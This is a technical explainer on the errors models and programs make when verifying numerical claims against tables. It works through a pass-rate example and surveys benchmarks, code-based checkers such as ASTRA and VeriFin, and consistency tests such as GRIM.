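In a comparison, one slip can affect both rates. If the checker counts one of B's failed runs as A's, A's rate falls from 75% to 69.2% (9/13) and B's rises from 60% to 66.7% (6/9). A's lead shrinks from 15 points to 2.6. Expressing the difference as a relative change can also magnify a slip. If the checker counts one extra pass for A, A's rate appears 38.9% higher than B's instead of 25% higher.

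### Errors over several steps

Checking the 15-point difference takes four counts, two divisions and a subtraction. If a checker gets each of these seven steps right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right 0.98⁷ = 86.8% of the time. This rises to 93.2% if each step is 99% reliable and falls to 69.8% at 95%. At 98% per step, a checker would make no errors in a report with 20 such comparisons only about 6% of the time.

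Errors in the seven steps are unlikely to be independent, because the counts come from the same reading of the table. If the checker assigns one of B's passed runs to A, all four counts are wrong. A model that tends to undercount lists of a certain length will probably do so again. A checker that misunderstands the rule for blank outcomes will probably misapply it to both agents.

For a single comparison, the chance of getting all seven steps right depends only modestly on whether errors coincide. If each step fails 2% of the time, that chance is 86% when no two errors ever coincide and 98% when they always do. If errors are independent, it is about 87%.

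Dependence between errors matters more across a whole report. If the 2% error rate comes from misunderstood rules, most reports will have no such error, but a few will have it in every percentage. Repeating the check is then a weak safeguard, because the checker may misunderstand the rule the same way each time.

### False alarms and misses

A wrong result is more likely to change the verdict on a true claim than on a false one. A true claim with an exact figure passes only if the checker's result matches it, so almost any error beyond the tolerance raises a false alarm. A false claim passes only if the error happens to produce the claimed figure. The table shows the effect of counting one pass too many, which gives 83.3% for A.

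| Claim | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed 75% of its runs | Supported | Refuted | False alarm |
| A passed 90% of its runs | Refuted | Refuted | Right verdict, wrong figure |
| A passed 83% of its runs | Refuted | Supported | Miss |
| A passed more than 70% of its runs | Supported | Supported | Right verdict, wrong figure |

Suppose the checker's result is wrong 13% of the time, as in the seven-step example, and one in ten wrong results matches the false claim being checked. The checker then rejects 13% of true claims but accepts only 1.3% of false ones. Some of the false claims it catches would still come with a wrong correction, such as "the real figure is 83.3%". A score based only on verdicts would miss these errors, as it does when a misread table leads to a right verdict.

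Misses become much more common when the checker's error depends on the claim. A model that has seen the claimed 75% may accept a doubtful count because it leads to that figure. The checker can also repeat the writer's mistake. If the writer wrongly dropped the two blank outcomes, a checker whose software also drops blanks by default will get the same false 75% every time and accept it. A random slip would rarely produce the same figure.

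A model can also miss an error after calculating correctly, as when Opus 5 accepted engineering designs that its own figures ruled out. In a further test on spinning disks, Yang and Wang gave the model a more explicit rule for choosing its verdict. It rejected 17 of 18 impossible designs, compared with 13 under the ordinary rule, and accepted all 18 valid ones both times. The gain of four could be due to chance, and the model had rejected only 9 of the 18 impossible designs in an earlier run.

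### Why most flags can be wrong

When most claims are true, even a fairly low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It would produce 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
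| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are correct, but only 5 of the 860 acceptances are wrong. The checker's overall accuracy is 90%, which is lower than the 95% it would get by accepting every claim.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the checker flags and f the share of true claims that it flags, then

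share of flags that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching all 50 false claims instead of 45 would raise the share of flags that are right only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 70%. The share also depends on how many of the claims are false. If half were, 90% of the original checker's flags would be right, so a test with many false claims can make a checker's flags look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

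Some models report errors in nearly all the correct financial statements they check. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave 14 models financial statements from large American companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. The test included 43 correct sets of statements and 62 sets with one altered number each. Nine models flagged 95% to 100% of the correct sets, while one flagged none.

The prompt may have contributed, because it listed simplified relationships to check, such as items adding up to a subtotal. A statement that shows only some of the items can fail such a check without containing an error. The same problem affected a program with fixed rules. With 15 reliable checks, the program raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. Panda then extended it to 30 checks, including some that needed items missing from the data, and the program caught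 every error but also flagged every correct statement.

Flags can also be wrong because of how the data was prepared. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a program that uses machine-readable copies of research papers to compare their claims with their own tables. The program reached a verdict on 40 claims and flagged 8 as contradicting the tables. Two were real errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, but four came from the machine-readable copies.

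He and colleagues also show that using the wrong group can make a true claim look false. One paper claims that a new measure predicts a model's accuracy better than an older one on four named datasets. The paper's table supports this, but it also includes a fifth dataset, where the older measure does much better (a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582). The claim explicitly excludes that dataset, so a checker that used all five rows would wrongly mark the claim as false.

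### Changing the numbers in claims

One way to test whether a model checks the numbers is to change the number in a true claim and see whether the verdict changes. Aarnes and Setty (2025) did this in *NumPert*, using real fact-checked claims about numbers from the QuanTemp dataset, and repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. The evidence is text rather than tables, and the models received the right evidence with each claim, so the tests mainly cover the final comparison between claim and evidence.

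The researchers made six kinds of change. The table shows how often two models correctly rejected claims that had been true before the change.

| Change | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number, in words | 3.5% becomes "thirty-five percent" | 86% | 86% |
| Different number, with "about" | 50 years becomes "about 5 years" | 93% | 92% |
| Range that excludes the number | 30 million becomes "10–15 million" | 93% | 92% |
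| Random number of the same length | 12 points becomes "47 points" | 90% | 92% |
| Minus sign added | 5% becomes "−5%" | 39% | 54% |
| Number hidden | 3.5% becomes "####" | 17% | 20% |
| Average over all changed claims | | 74% | 74% |

These figures leave out answers without a readable verdict, which made up about 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers and 14% of Gemini's.

Both models were better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. On the original claims, GPT-5.4 Pro got 95% of the false ones right but only 78% of the true ones. Gemini got 91% and 75%. This tendency to reject claims also raises the scores in the table, because some of the altered claims that GPT-5.4 Pro rejected were probably among the 22% of true claims it had already rejected before their numbers were changed.

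If GPT-5.4 Pro made errors at the same rates on the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, it would raise about 48 correct flags and 208 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. This is only an illustration, because fact-checkers choose claims that are worth disputing, and 70% of the original claims in this test were false.

### How much the hidden numbers matter

The average of 74% makes the two models look worse at checking numbers than they are. Hidden numbers account for about a fifth of the altered claims but nearly two thirds of the errors. If we exclude the claims with hidden numbers and weight the other changes by number of claims, the averages rise to about 87% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 88% for Gemini. If we also exclude the minus-sign changes, both are about 90%.

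"False" is also a debatable label for a claim with a hidden number. "The unemployment rate fell to ####" contains no figure that the evidence could contradict, so "not decidable" would be a more natural verdict, but the models could only choose between true and false.

The test does reveal a weakness, however. In *NumPert*, models often filled in the hidden number from the evidence and then called the claim true, which is completing the claim instead of checking it. Similarly, they often read an added minus sign as a typing error and ignored it.

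Training results suggest that rejecting claims with hidden numbers is largely a separate convention from spotting wrong numbers. Aarnes and Setty trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on every kind of change except hidden numbers. It then rejected 96% to 98% of claims with the other changes but only 13% of those with hidden numbers.

### Training models on altered claims

A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on unaltered claims gives the clearest evidence that a model can score well without checking numbers. It got 96% of true claims and 97% of false ones right. But when the researchers altered the numbers in the true claims, it rejected only 9% of them. Even when they used random numbers, it rejected only 12.5%. It had apparently learned to recognise true claims by something other than their numbers.

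Adversarial fine-tuning, which adds altered claims to the training data, largely solved this problem. Qwen3-8B then rejected 97.7% of the altered claims, up from 62.8% before any training, and still accepted 93.2% of the original true ones. A version trained only on altered claims rejected 98.7%.

Aarnes and Setty stress that even the smallest model they trained, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 88.4% to 74.0%. Most of that lead comes from the hidden numbers, which the small model had learned to reject. Excluding those, it averages about 85%, slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro's 87%, while the trained Qwen3-8B still leads with about 97%.

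Training helped most with small errors, which are easy to overlook. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 95.5% when the altered number was within 10% of the original, and from 96.7% to 99.6% when the difference was more than 100%. Counting one extra pass for agent A raises the rate by 11% in relative terms, so errors from small tables often fall in the harder part of this range.

The improvement didn't carry over to a test in which the evidence changed instead of the claim. This test used VitaminC, which pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia before and after an edit. One version of the sentence supports the claim and the other refutes it, and in the pairs used here the two versions differ by a number. The untrained Qwen3-8B got both verdicts right for 84.3% of the pairs, but the version trained on altered claims did so for 54.5%.

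The trained model accepted the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" although the evidence gave $24.9 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which is the wrong test for a claim that a number exceeds a limit. It might also accept "A passed more than 75% of its runs" when A passed 9 of 12, which is exactly 75%. A prompt describing this mistake recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Training on both kinds of example solved the problem, with 98.2% accuracy on QuanTemp and 98.3% on VitaminC.

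### Rounding treated as falsehood

A checker can wrongly reject a claim even when its counts and denominators are right, if it requires too exact a match. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had one model write claims from OECD statistics and two models check them against the figures. One checker, Llama 3.3 70B, often marked claims false for any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. The other, a large Qwen3 model, marked about 5% of the claims false, mostly because of minor rounding.

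*NumPert* rounded the numbers in true claims or replaced them with ranges, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. Rounding caused many false alarms in some models but few in others. The table shows how often four models accepted the claims.

| Model | Original | Rounded, with "about" | Range that includes the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% |
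| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| o3 | 76% | 75% | 78% |

GPT-5 and o3, both reasoning models, handled the changes much better. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 78% of the original true claims, 77% of those with "about" added and 82% of those with a suitable range. Rounding therefore doesn't explain most of its false alarms.

Making a checker stricter can replace misses with false alarms. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the difference between a claimed $330,000 and the $300,000 in the evidence as minor. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of wrong numbers to the prompt, it treated the difference as significant. With reasoning on, the model rejected 88% of claims with an added minus sign when given the examples, up from 59% without them. But it also accepted fewer of the original true claims, 63% instead of 72%.

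Too wide a tolerance has the opposite effect. Panda measured this with the 15-check program and errors that were mostly 0.5% to 20% of the correct value.

| Tolerance | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

A wider tolerance brought no benefit here, because the correct statements satisfied all 15 checks exactly and never caused a false alarm.

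Rounding can also remove a clue that makes errors easy to find. The altered numbers in Panda's main test could have extra decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. One model caught every error in this form. When Panda rounded the altered numbers to match the rest of the statement, the same model caught only 79% of them.

A sensible tolerance depends on how precisely the table reports its figures. The program built by He and colleagues returns "inconclusive" when two values differ by less than half a unit in the last decimal place of the less precise one. For example, a table that gives one rate as 75% and another as 75.3% can't show which is higher.

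The same applies to differences. If a table gives only 67% and 45%, the exact difference could be anywhere between 21 and 23 points, so the table can neither confirm nor refute a claim of 21.8 points.

### What claim-checking datasets test

High scores on common claim-checking tests are weak evidence that a model avoids any of these problems, because the tests rarely require a calculation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined nine widely used datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini check about 30,400 claims against documents and explain its reasoning, then kept the 24,100 explanations that led to the right answer. From a sample of 1,000, they identified six main ways of reaching a verdict.

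Of the six ways of checking a claim, by far the most common was to find a passage that directly supports or contradicts it. None of the six was numerical calculation. Step-by-step checking was rare, and even the dataset that required it most often did so in only about 0.9% of cases. The datasets also differ, and in one, roughly half the claims required combining information from several places.

Rao and Callison-Burch report 27,988 instances of direct matching among 24,100 explanations, which would be 116%, so the correct denominator and the exact share are unclear. The count may include explanations that they later removed, or some explanations may contain more than one instance.

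Keeping only correct answers may also have made the datasets look easier than they are. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label on about 21% of the claims, and those could include many of the ones that need calculation. The analysis relies on explanations from a single model, and another model might have reached the same verdicts differently.

Separate tests on mathematical claims show that such datasets can overlook arithmetic errors. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small 1-billion-parameter model on the explanations and tested it on claims based on school mathematics problems. Both this model and a specialised 7-billion-parameter claim checker did little better than guessing. Arithmetic caused 43% of the small model's errors. In a problem about duck eggs, it miscalculated Janet's income and rejected the true claim that she makes $18 a day.

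## Letting code do the counting and arithmetic

When a model checks a claim by writing a program or database query, the code does the counting and division, and the model or a fixed rule compares the result with the claimed number. The model still decides which runs belong in the group and writes that decision into the code.

The idea is older than today's language models. AggChecker was turning claims into SQL queries in 2018, and *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* cites several program-based checkers from 2020 to 2022. For language models, *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites Program of Thoughts (2022) and Program-Aided Language Models (2023). In both methods, the model writes its reasoning as a program and an outside interpreter computes the answer.

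Song and colleagues also measured how much a reliable count helps models answer questions that depend on the number of distinct items in long records. On 174 questions, supplying a close estimate of the count raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 56.3 percentage points over an immediate answer and by 63.2 points over written reasoning. On a larger set of 3,969 questions, accuracy was 99.2% with estimated counts and 100.0% with exact ones. The method assumes that software can already identify each item, so these gains don't apply to mistakes in choosing what to count.

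### The 24 runs in SQL and Python

Suppose the table of runs has an extra column, "passed", with 1 for a passed run, 0 for a failed run and an empty cell for a run with no result. Here are two reasonable SQL queries for A's pass rate:

```sql
SELECT AVG(100.0 * passed) FROM runs WHERE agent = 'A';
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(passed) / COUNT(*) FROM runs WHERE agent = 'A';
```

Both select A's 14 rows. AVG skips empty cells, so the first query divides the nine passes by 12 and returns 75%. COUNT(*) counts every row, so the second query divides the same nine passes by 14 and returns 64.3%. The same thing happens in pandas, a widely used Python library for tables:

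```python
a = runs[runs["agent"] == "A"]
a["passed"].mean()            # 0.75
a["passed"].sum() / len(a)    # 0.643
```

All four calculations run without errors or warnings. The denominator depends on which of two ordinary ways the model uses to write an average.

Whether `mean()` includes blank runs can also depend on the column. If the model works from the original outcomes and writes `(a["outcome"] == "passed").mean()`, pandas normally returns 64.3%. An empty cell isn't equal to "passed", so the two blank runs, which `mean()` left out in the other case, count here as runs that didn't pass.

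A more informative query returns the counts instead of a finished percentage:

```sql
SELECT agent, SUM(passed) AS passes,
       COUNT(passed) AS with_result, COUNT(*) AS all_runs
FROM runs GROUP BY agent;
```

The code returns 9, 12 and 14 for A, and 6, 10 and 10 for B. These counts show that A's rate, unlike B's, depends on how the testers treated two runs.

### Queries that run and give a wrong answer

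A database rejects a query with a misspelled column name or faulty syntax, but it will run a valid query that answers a different question from the one intended. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors from semantic errors, such as a wrong filter, and notes that finding a semantic error takes either a known correct answer or a person. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) examined 174 queries that ran normally but returned the wrong data. An estimated 60–70% grouped the data wrongly, and another 15–20% left out or reversed a condition.

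Results on claims are similar. In *ClaimDB*, the queries of the two best models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ran successfully 93% and 99% of the time, but their verdicts were right for only 82.7% and 80.9% of claims. GPT-5 mini misjudged about a quarter of the true claims, nearly always calling them false. The models also gave a true-or-false verdict on 22% and 32% of the claims that the database couldn't settle.

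Joining two tables can inflate a denominator. One question in BIRD, a widely used collection of database questions with reference queries, is what share of the cards without a power value have a French translation. The reference query joined the cards to a table with one row per translation, so a card with eight translations counted eight times in the denominator, while only its French row counted in the numerator. The query returned 12.97%, but counting each card once gives 47.96% (14,892 of 31,053), according to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). Because the error was in the reference query, a model that wrote a correct query would have been marked wrong.

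The same could happen to agent A. If a separate log had one entry for each passed run and two for each failed run, joining it to A's 12 runs with a result would produce 15 rows, and the pass rate would come out as 9/15, or 60%.

Scripts that prepare data can introduce errors before any counting starts. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), the weakest model tested, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced plausible columns. But the scripts coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the error. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same regression coefficients as the correct data.

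A model may also treat missing values differently from one run to the next. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran the same analysis ten times in each configuration. The code was almost always valid, but unstated choices about missing values and which records to include led to separate clusters of estimates.

Researchers don't agree on a default either. *ROSE* (2026), a method for judging queries, tells its judge that missing values shouldn't affect the result of a percentage question. That rule favours 12 as A's denominator, even if the testers had agreed to count unfinished runs. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) treats the handling of missing values as an ambiguity, and creates unclear questions by deleting phrases such as "treat null as 0" from clear ones. This approach fits the claim about A better, since the claim doesn't specify the group.

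Running the queries on data chosen to separate them can reveal such differences. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. For A's pass rate, a table with one passed run and one blank run is enough, because the two SQL queries return 100% and 50%. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) takes queries that gave the expected result on one database and reruns them on a second, built to show whether they follow stated rules about missing values. Testing the queries on B's runs alone would not reveal the difference, since both return 60%.

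### ASTRA's generated programs

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, built a system that answers each table question both by reading and by running code. It works in four steps:

1. A model rearranges the table into a tree in which each value sits under its full set of headings. Software checks for missing cells and misplaced headings, and the model revises the tree if there are too many.
2. The model reads the relevant branches and works out an answer in words.
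3. The model also writes a Python program after seeing an outline of the tree without most of its values. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. If the two answers differ, a small model, Qwen3-8B, chooses between them.

The table shows the accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 as the main model. HiTab contains statistical tables and requires more calculation, while SSTQA contains irregular spreadsheets.

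| Method | HiTab | SSTQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Code | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Small model chooses | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 94.1% | 86.1% |

Code helped on HiTab but did worse than reading on SSTQA, where more questions depend on interpreting the wording.

In one case study, the question asked for the average standard error of sales from month 1 to month 18, but only months 5 to 18 had values. Two systems found all 14 values but added them incorrectly in text, getting about 48,154 and 47,596 instead of about 51,596, so their averages were too low. ASTRA's program added the values correctly and returned an average of 3,685.45.

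The program also left the four empty months out of the denominator, dividing by 14 as the reference answer does. Dividing by all 18 months would have given about 2,866. Leaving them out is probably sensible, since an unknown error isn't zero, but a reader can't tell from the question or the final figure that they were left out.

In another case, the systems had to count expense records with an empty summary. ASTRA's program returned the correct answer, 26. One system that worked by reading answered 29, and another found only 4 of the empty cells. A third, ST-Raptor, planned a sequence of table operations but dropped the condition "is empty", so it correctly counted all 46 records in the table instead of only those with an empty summary.

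A third question asked how many items the table listed under fixed expenses. ASTRA's program counted nine, which matched the reference answer, but that count included rows such as "Total". Someone who wanted the number of separate expenses would have left those rows out.

Guo and colleagues also examined 60 failures. The most common problem, especially with code, was a program written for the wrong tree structure. Other programs added values when the question required an average, or read "1,000" as text instead of a number.

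### VeriFin's formal checks

VeriFin, Hall and colleagues' checker for financial answers, limits the model more tightly. It uses company filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its meaning, period and unit. One test question asked for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, with the total removed from the evidence.

In VeriFin, a language model first proposes which figures to use, for which period, in which unit and with which formula. Software then looks up each figure in the filing and uses the value it finds there, even if the model copied a different number. The formula must come from the question, the calculations the company declares in its filing, a prepared list of financial definitions or the filing's text. If a figure or formula has no such source, VeriFin gives no verdict.

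For Apple, the figures are $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. A program called Z3, which determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all hold at once, checks three conditions:

x₁ = 34,550 and x₂ = 27,601

total = x₁ + x₂

|total − claimed value| ≤ 0.5

A claim of $62,151 million satisfies all three, but one of $62,511 million doesn't. VeriFin accepts the first and rejects the second.

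Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table gives results for three of the models on XBRLFiling, the largest set, with 600 questions.

| Model that answered | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | No verdict | Share of rejections that were right |
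|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 2 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 7.5% |

The benefit was large for Qwen3-30B. A language model judging the same answers accepted 87 wrong ones and only 166 correct ones. But GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes that VeriFin raised 37 false alarms while catching three errors. The language model judge did slightly worse, missing one error and raising about 43 false alarms.

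XBRLFiling also suits VeriFin because the researchers built its questions from the calculations that companies declare, which VeriFin can use as formulas. On the other two sets, VeriFin gave no verdict on 80 of 403 GPT-5.5 answers in one and 20 of 67 in the other.

Some false alarms occurred because the plan gave Z3 the wrong problem, which Z3 then solved correctly. In one, VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again.

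A similar checker for the test runs could confirm that 9/12 is 75% if the testers' notes specified runs with a result as the denominator. If the notes didn't specify which runs to include, the checker would have no authorised formula and should give no verdict.

### Missing conditions in official statistics

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write queries for tables from Statistics Netherlands. These tables break figures down by dimensions such as region, year or type of school. Each dimension's values are written as codes, so "primary schools" might appear as A025280, and the model has to find the right code in the accompanying descriptions.

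The table shows the problems in queries for the 308 English test questions when the models received the correct tables. The percentages for wrong aggregation are out of only the queries that ran, and the other percentages are out of all queries.

| Problem | Claude 5 Sonnet | GPT 6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't run | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Wrong aggregation, such as a sum instead of an average | 8.6% | 4.6% |
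| Missing dimension | 19.0% | 17.7% |

A missing dimension usually changes the group. In the table of runs, where "agent" is a dimension, a query that leaves out the condition "agent = A" covers 22 runs instead of 12 and again returns the two agents' combined pass rate, 68.2%. If the query uses B's code by mistake, it covers 10 runs and returns 60%. Filtering on a wrong code was the more common mistake, accounting for 60–75% of the queries with a missing dimension, depending on the model.

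The benchmark includes a question about the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. Without the condition "Roman Catholic", the query would average over schools of every denomination. If the table also had a row for all denominations together, the query would include that row too.

Across all the tests, only 76% of the runnable queries that selected exactly the right data also returned exactly the right numbers. The rest probably went wrong in aggregation or in conditions on ranges, which the measure of selection doesn't cover.

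Questions about proportions were among the harder ones, but the English test had only 20 of them. When the models also had to find the tables, a third of Claude's runnable proportion queries used the wrong aggregation. GPT 6 made this mistake in only one query, but 7 of its 20 queries didn't run.

The benchmark's strictest scores make the models look much worse than they are. No model got more than 16% of answers fully right, even under the more lenient of two comparisons. But in 17–53% of cases, depending on the test, the query selected the right data and returned the right numbers and still scored zero, usually only because it left out columns in the reference answer, such as the region and year named in the question.

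Asking a second model might not catch a wrong group, because all four tested models chose wrong dimensions on 45 of the 307 English questions that they all answered.

### Making the model state its denominator

A checker can require the model to fill in a fixed set of fields instead of returning only a percentage or a verdict. The table shows how this could work for agent A if the claim is read as excluding unfinished runs.

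| Field | Entry for A | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in words | Runs of agent A that passed or failed | A lost condition or the wrong group |
| Selected rows | The run numbers of all 12 runs | Skipped rows, repeated rows or runs of B |
| Numerator | 9 passed runs | A miscount, or a passed run read as failed |
| Denominator | 12 runs with a result | A miscount or division by another group |
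| Unit | Percentage of runs | Runs confused with tasks, or points with relative change |
| Missing values | 2 runs without a result, left out | An unstated choice between 12 and 14 |

Software can check most of these entries against one another. It can look up the 12 run numbers, confirm that each belongs to A, count the passes and recompute the rate. It can also confirm that the 12 selected runs and the 2 excluded ones add up to A's total of 14. These checks would catch errors that cancel out, such as a rate of 6/8 from a checker that skipped four runs.

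Software can also check units if the table's descriptions include them. In Lageweg and colleagues' benchmark, a query counts as wrong if it adds incompatible quantities, such as a weight and an amount of money, or adds the percentages of two different measures.

Software can't decide from these fields alone whether to use 12 or 14 runs, but a person can see from the missing-values field that there is a choice to make.

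Existing systems use parts of this format. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for table questions and claims, asks a model for the shortest query that can verify a statement and one sentence on why it is minimal. Software can run the query, but the output has no field for the group or the missing values. In another prompt, *CRAFT* tells the model that the table always contains enough information and that it must not decline to answer. That instruction would rule out the answer "not decidable" for the claim about A.

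*DataSTORM* (2026), which writes reports from databases, links numerical claims to SQL queries. One of its developers checked 50 such claims from 18 reports. The developer judged that the query computed the right quantity for 47 claims and was unsure about the other three. The number in the text matched the query's result for 43 claims and didn't match for five, while two were unclear. Linking a number to its query therefore doesn't ensure that the model copies the result correctly, but software could insert the number instead.

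The sample is small. The test also had no comparison with reports that lacked the links, so it shows how accurate the linked claims were but not how many errors the links prevented. Neither system tested all six fields together.

### What code removes and what it costs

Code deals with the four kinds of error very differently.

| Kind of error | Effect of code | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
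| Misreading | Much rarer if the program reads the original file | The model copies cells into the program, or the program reads numbers as text |
| Miscounting | Almost eliminated once the condition is right | A join repeats rows |
| Miscalculating | Almost eliminated | The program uses the wrong operation |
| Wrong denominator | Remains | A default, a lost condition or a wrong code changes the group |

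How much code helps with misreading depends on how the data enters the program. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* compared SQL and Python on 100 SciTab claims with Qwen3-32B. The model got 17 claims right only with SQL and 7 only with Python. With Python, it often typed table cells into the program, which led to mistakes. If it typed one of A's passed runs as a failure, the program would correctly compute 8/12 from the wrong data.

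Using code doesn't fix a wrong denominator, because the model still has to choose how the code treats missing values. In tests by Gu and colleagues, code barely helped o4-mini on tables with gaps.

Weaker models may lose more accuracy through programming errors than they gain by having code do the arithmetic. With ASTRA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of SSTQA questions correctly by reading but only 10.5% with code. In the SciTab tests, only 42% of Qwen3-32B's SQL attempts succeeded before the researchers improved its instructions. The smaller Qwen3-8B sometimes answered "not enough info" or "refutes" because its query had failed, even though it could judge the same claim correctly by reasoning in words.

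Running code also takes time, since the model has to write a program and wait for the result. ASTRA took 29 to 94 seconds on average to convert a table and another 6 to 12 seconds to answer each question. A plain table of 24 rows needs no conversion, and a query over it finishes almost instantly. For a table like that, most of the extra work is reading the query to see which runs it includes.

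## Consistency checks, and how well AI reviewers find numerical errors

Code can recount agent A's passes only if the checker has the 24 rows. Readers of a finished report often have only its totals and percentages, but they can still use simple arithmetic to find contradictions among them.

### Totals and shares

The parts of a total must add up to that total. In the summary of the test runs, A's row gives 9 + 3 + 2 = 14, and the column of passes gives 9 + 6 = 15. If someone types A's passes as 8, neither sum matches its stated total, and the wrong cell is where the row and column cross.

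Checking the sums won't catch some errors. If whoever made the summary counted one of B's passed runs as A's, A would have 10 passes in 15 runs and B would have 5 in 9. The rows and columns would still add up, and the total would still be 24.

Shares of a whole must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Of A's 14 runs, 64.3% passed, 21.4% failed and 14.3% had no result. In whole percentages that is 64 + 21 + 14 = 99, so a checker that requires exactly 100 would wrongly report an error. Each rounded share can be off by half a point, so the sum of three shares can differ from 100 by up to 1.5 points.

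Suppose the report gives A's results as 75% passed, 25% failed and 14% without a result. These add up to 114%, because the writer divided the passes and failures by 12 and the blank runs by 14. Each percentage is correct for its own group, so the mismatch is visible only in the sum. The check works only for categories that don't overlap. For example, "passed at least once" and "passed both times" can add up to more than 100% of the tasks without any error.

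### Percentages that no count can produce

A pass rate also has to be possible for the number of runs in its group. Passing 75% of 14 runs would require 10.5 passes. Ten passes give 71.4% and eleven give 78.6%, so "A passed 75% of its 14 runs" is wrong whatever the rows contain.

The group sizes in the table are 10, 12, 14, 22 and 24 runs. Only 12 and 24 can give 75%, and 24 would require 18 passes, but the table has only 15. The writer therefore almost certainly divided by 12, though this doesn't show whether 12 was the right denominator.

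Suppose a report states that A had 12 runs with a result, then gets the pass rate wrong in one of the following ways.

| Error | Reported rate | Nearest possible rates for 12 runs | Does the check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by all of A's runs (9/14) | 64% | 58.3% and 66.7% | Yes |
| Divides by all runs of both agents (9/24) | 38% | 33.3% and 41.7% | Yes |
| Divides by all passes (9/15) | 60% | 58.3% and 66.7% | Yes |
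| Works out 9/12 as 0.72 | 72% | 66.7% and 75% | Yes |
| Counts one pass too few (8/12) | 67% | 66.7% | No |
| Reads a failed run as passed (10/12) | 83% | 83.3% | No |

The check finds all three wrong denominators, which code can't prevent. It misses the wrong counts, but using code prevents most of those. The check depends on the report stating the group size and on the group being small.

With n runs, the possible rates are 100/n percentage points apart. With 14 runs, only 15 of the 101 whole percentages are possible, so the check would reject about 85% of wrong figures picked at random. With 50 runs, it would reject about half. With 100 or more, every whole percentage is possible, so the check rejects nothing. If rates are reported to one decimal place, the check can still reject some wrong figures for any number of runs below 1,000.

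### The GRIM test

Psychologists know this idea as the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) applied it to averages of whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Multiplying the average by the number of answers must give a whole number, allowing for rounding. A percentage is a special case. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, A's average is 0.75.

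*Tools of the data detective*, a 2025 review of such methods, gives the example of 25 people with a reported average mood of 6.98. Their scores would have to add up to 174.5, which is impossible if each score is a whole number. The nearest possible averages are 174/25 = 6.96 and 175/25 = 7.00.

Brown and Heathers started with 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. The abstract's figure of "around half" is right for the 71 testable articles, but the 36 are only 14% of the original 260. The researchers requested the data behind 21 articles, and three needed extensive corrections.

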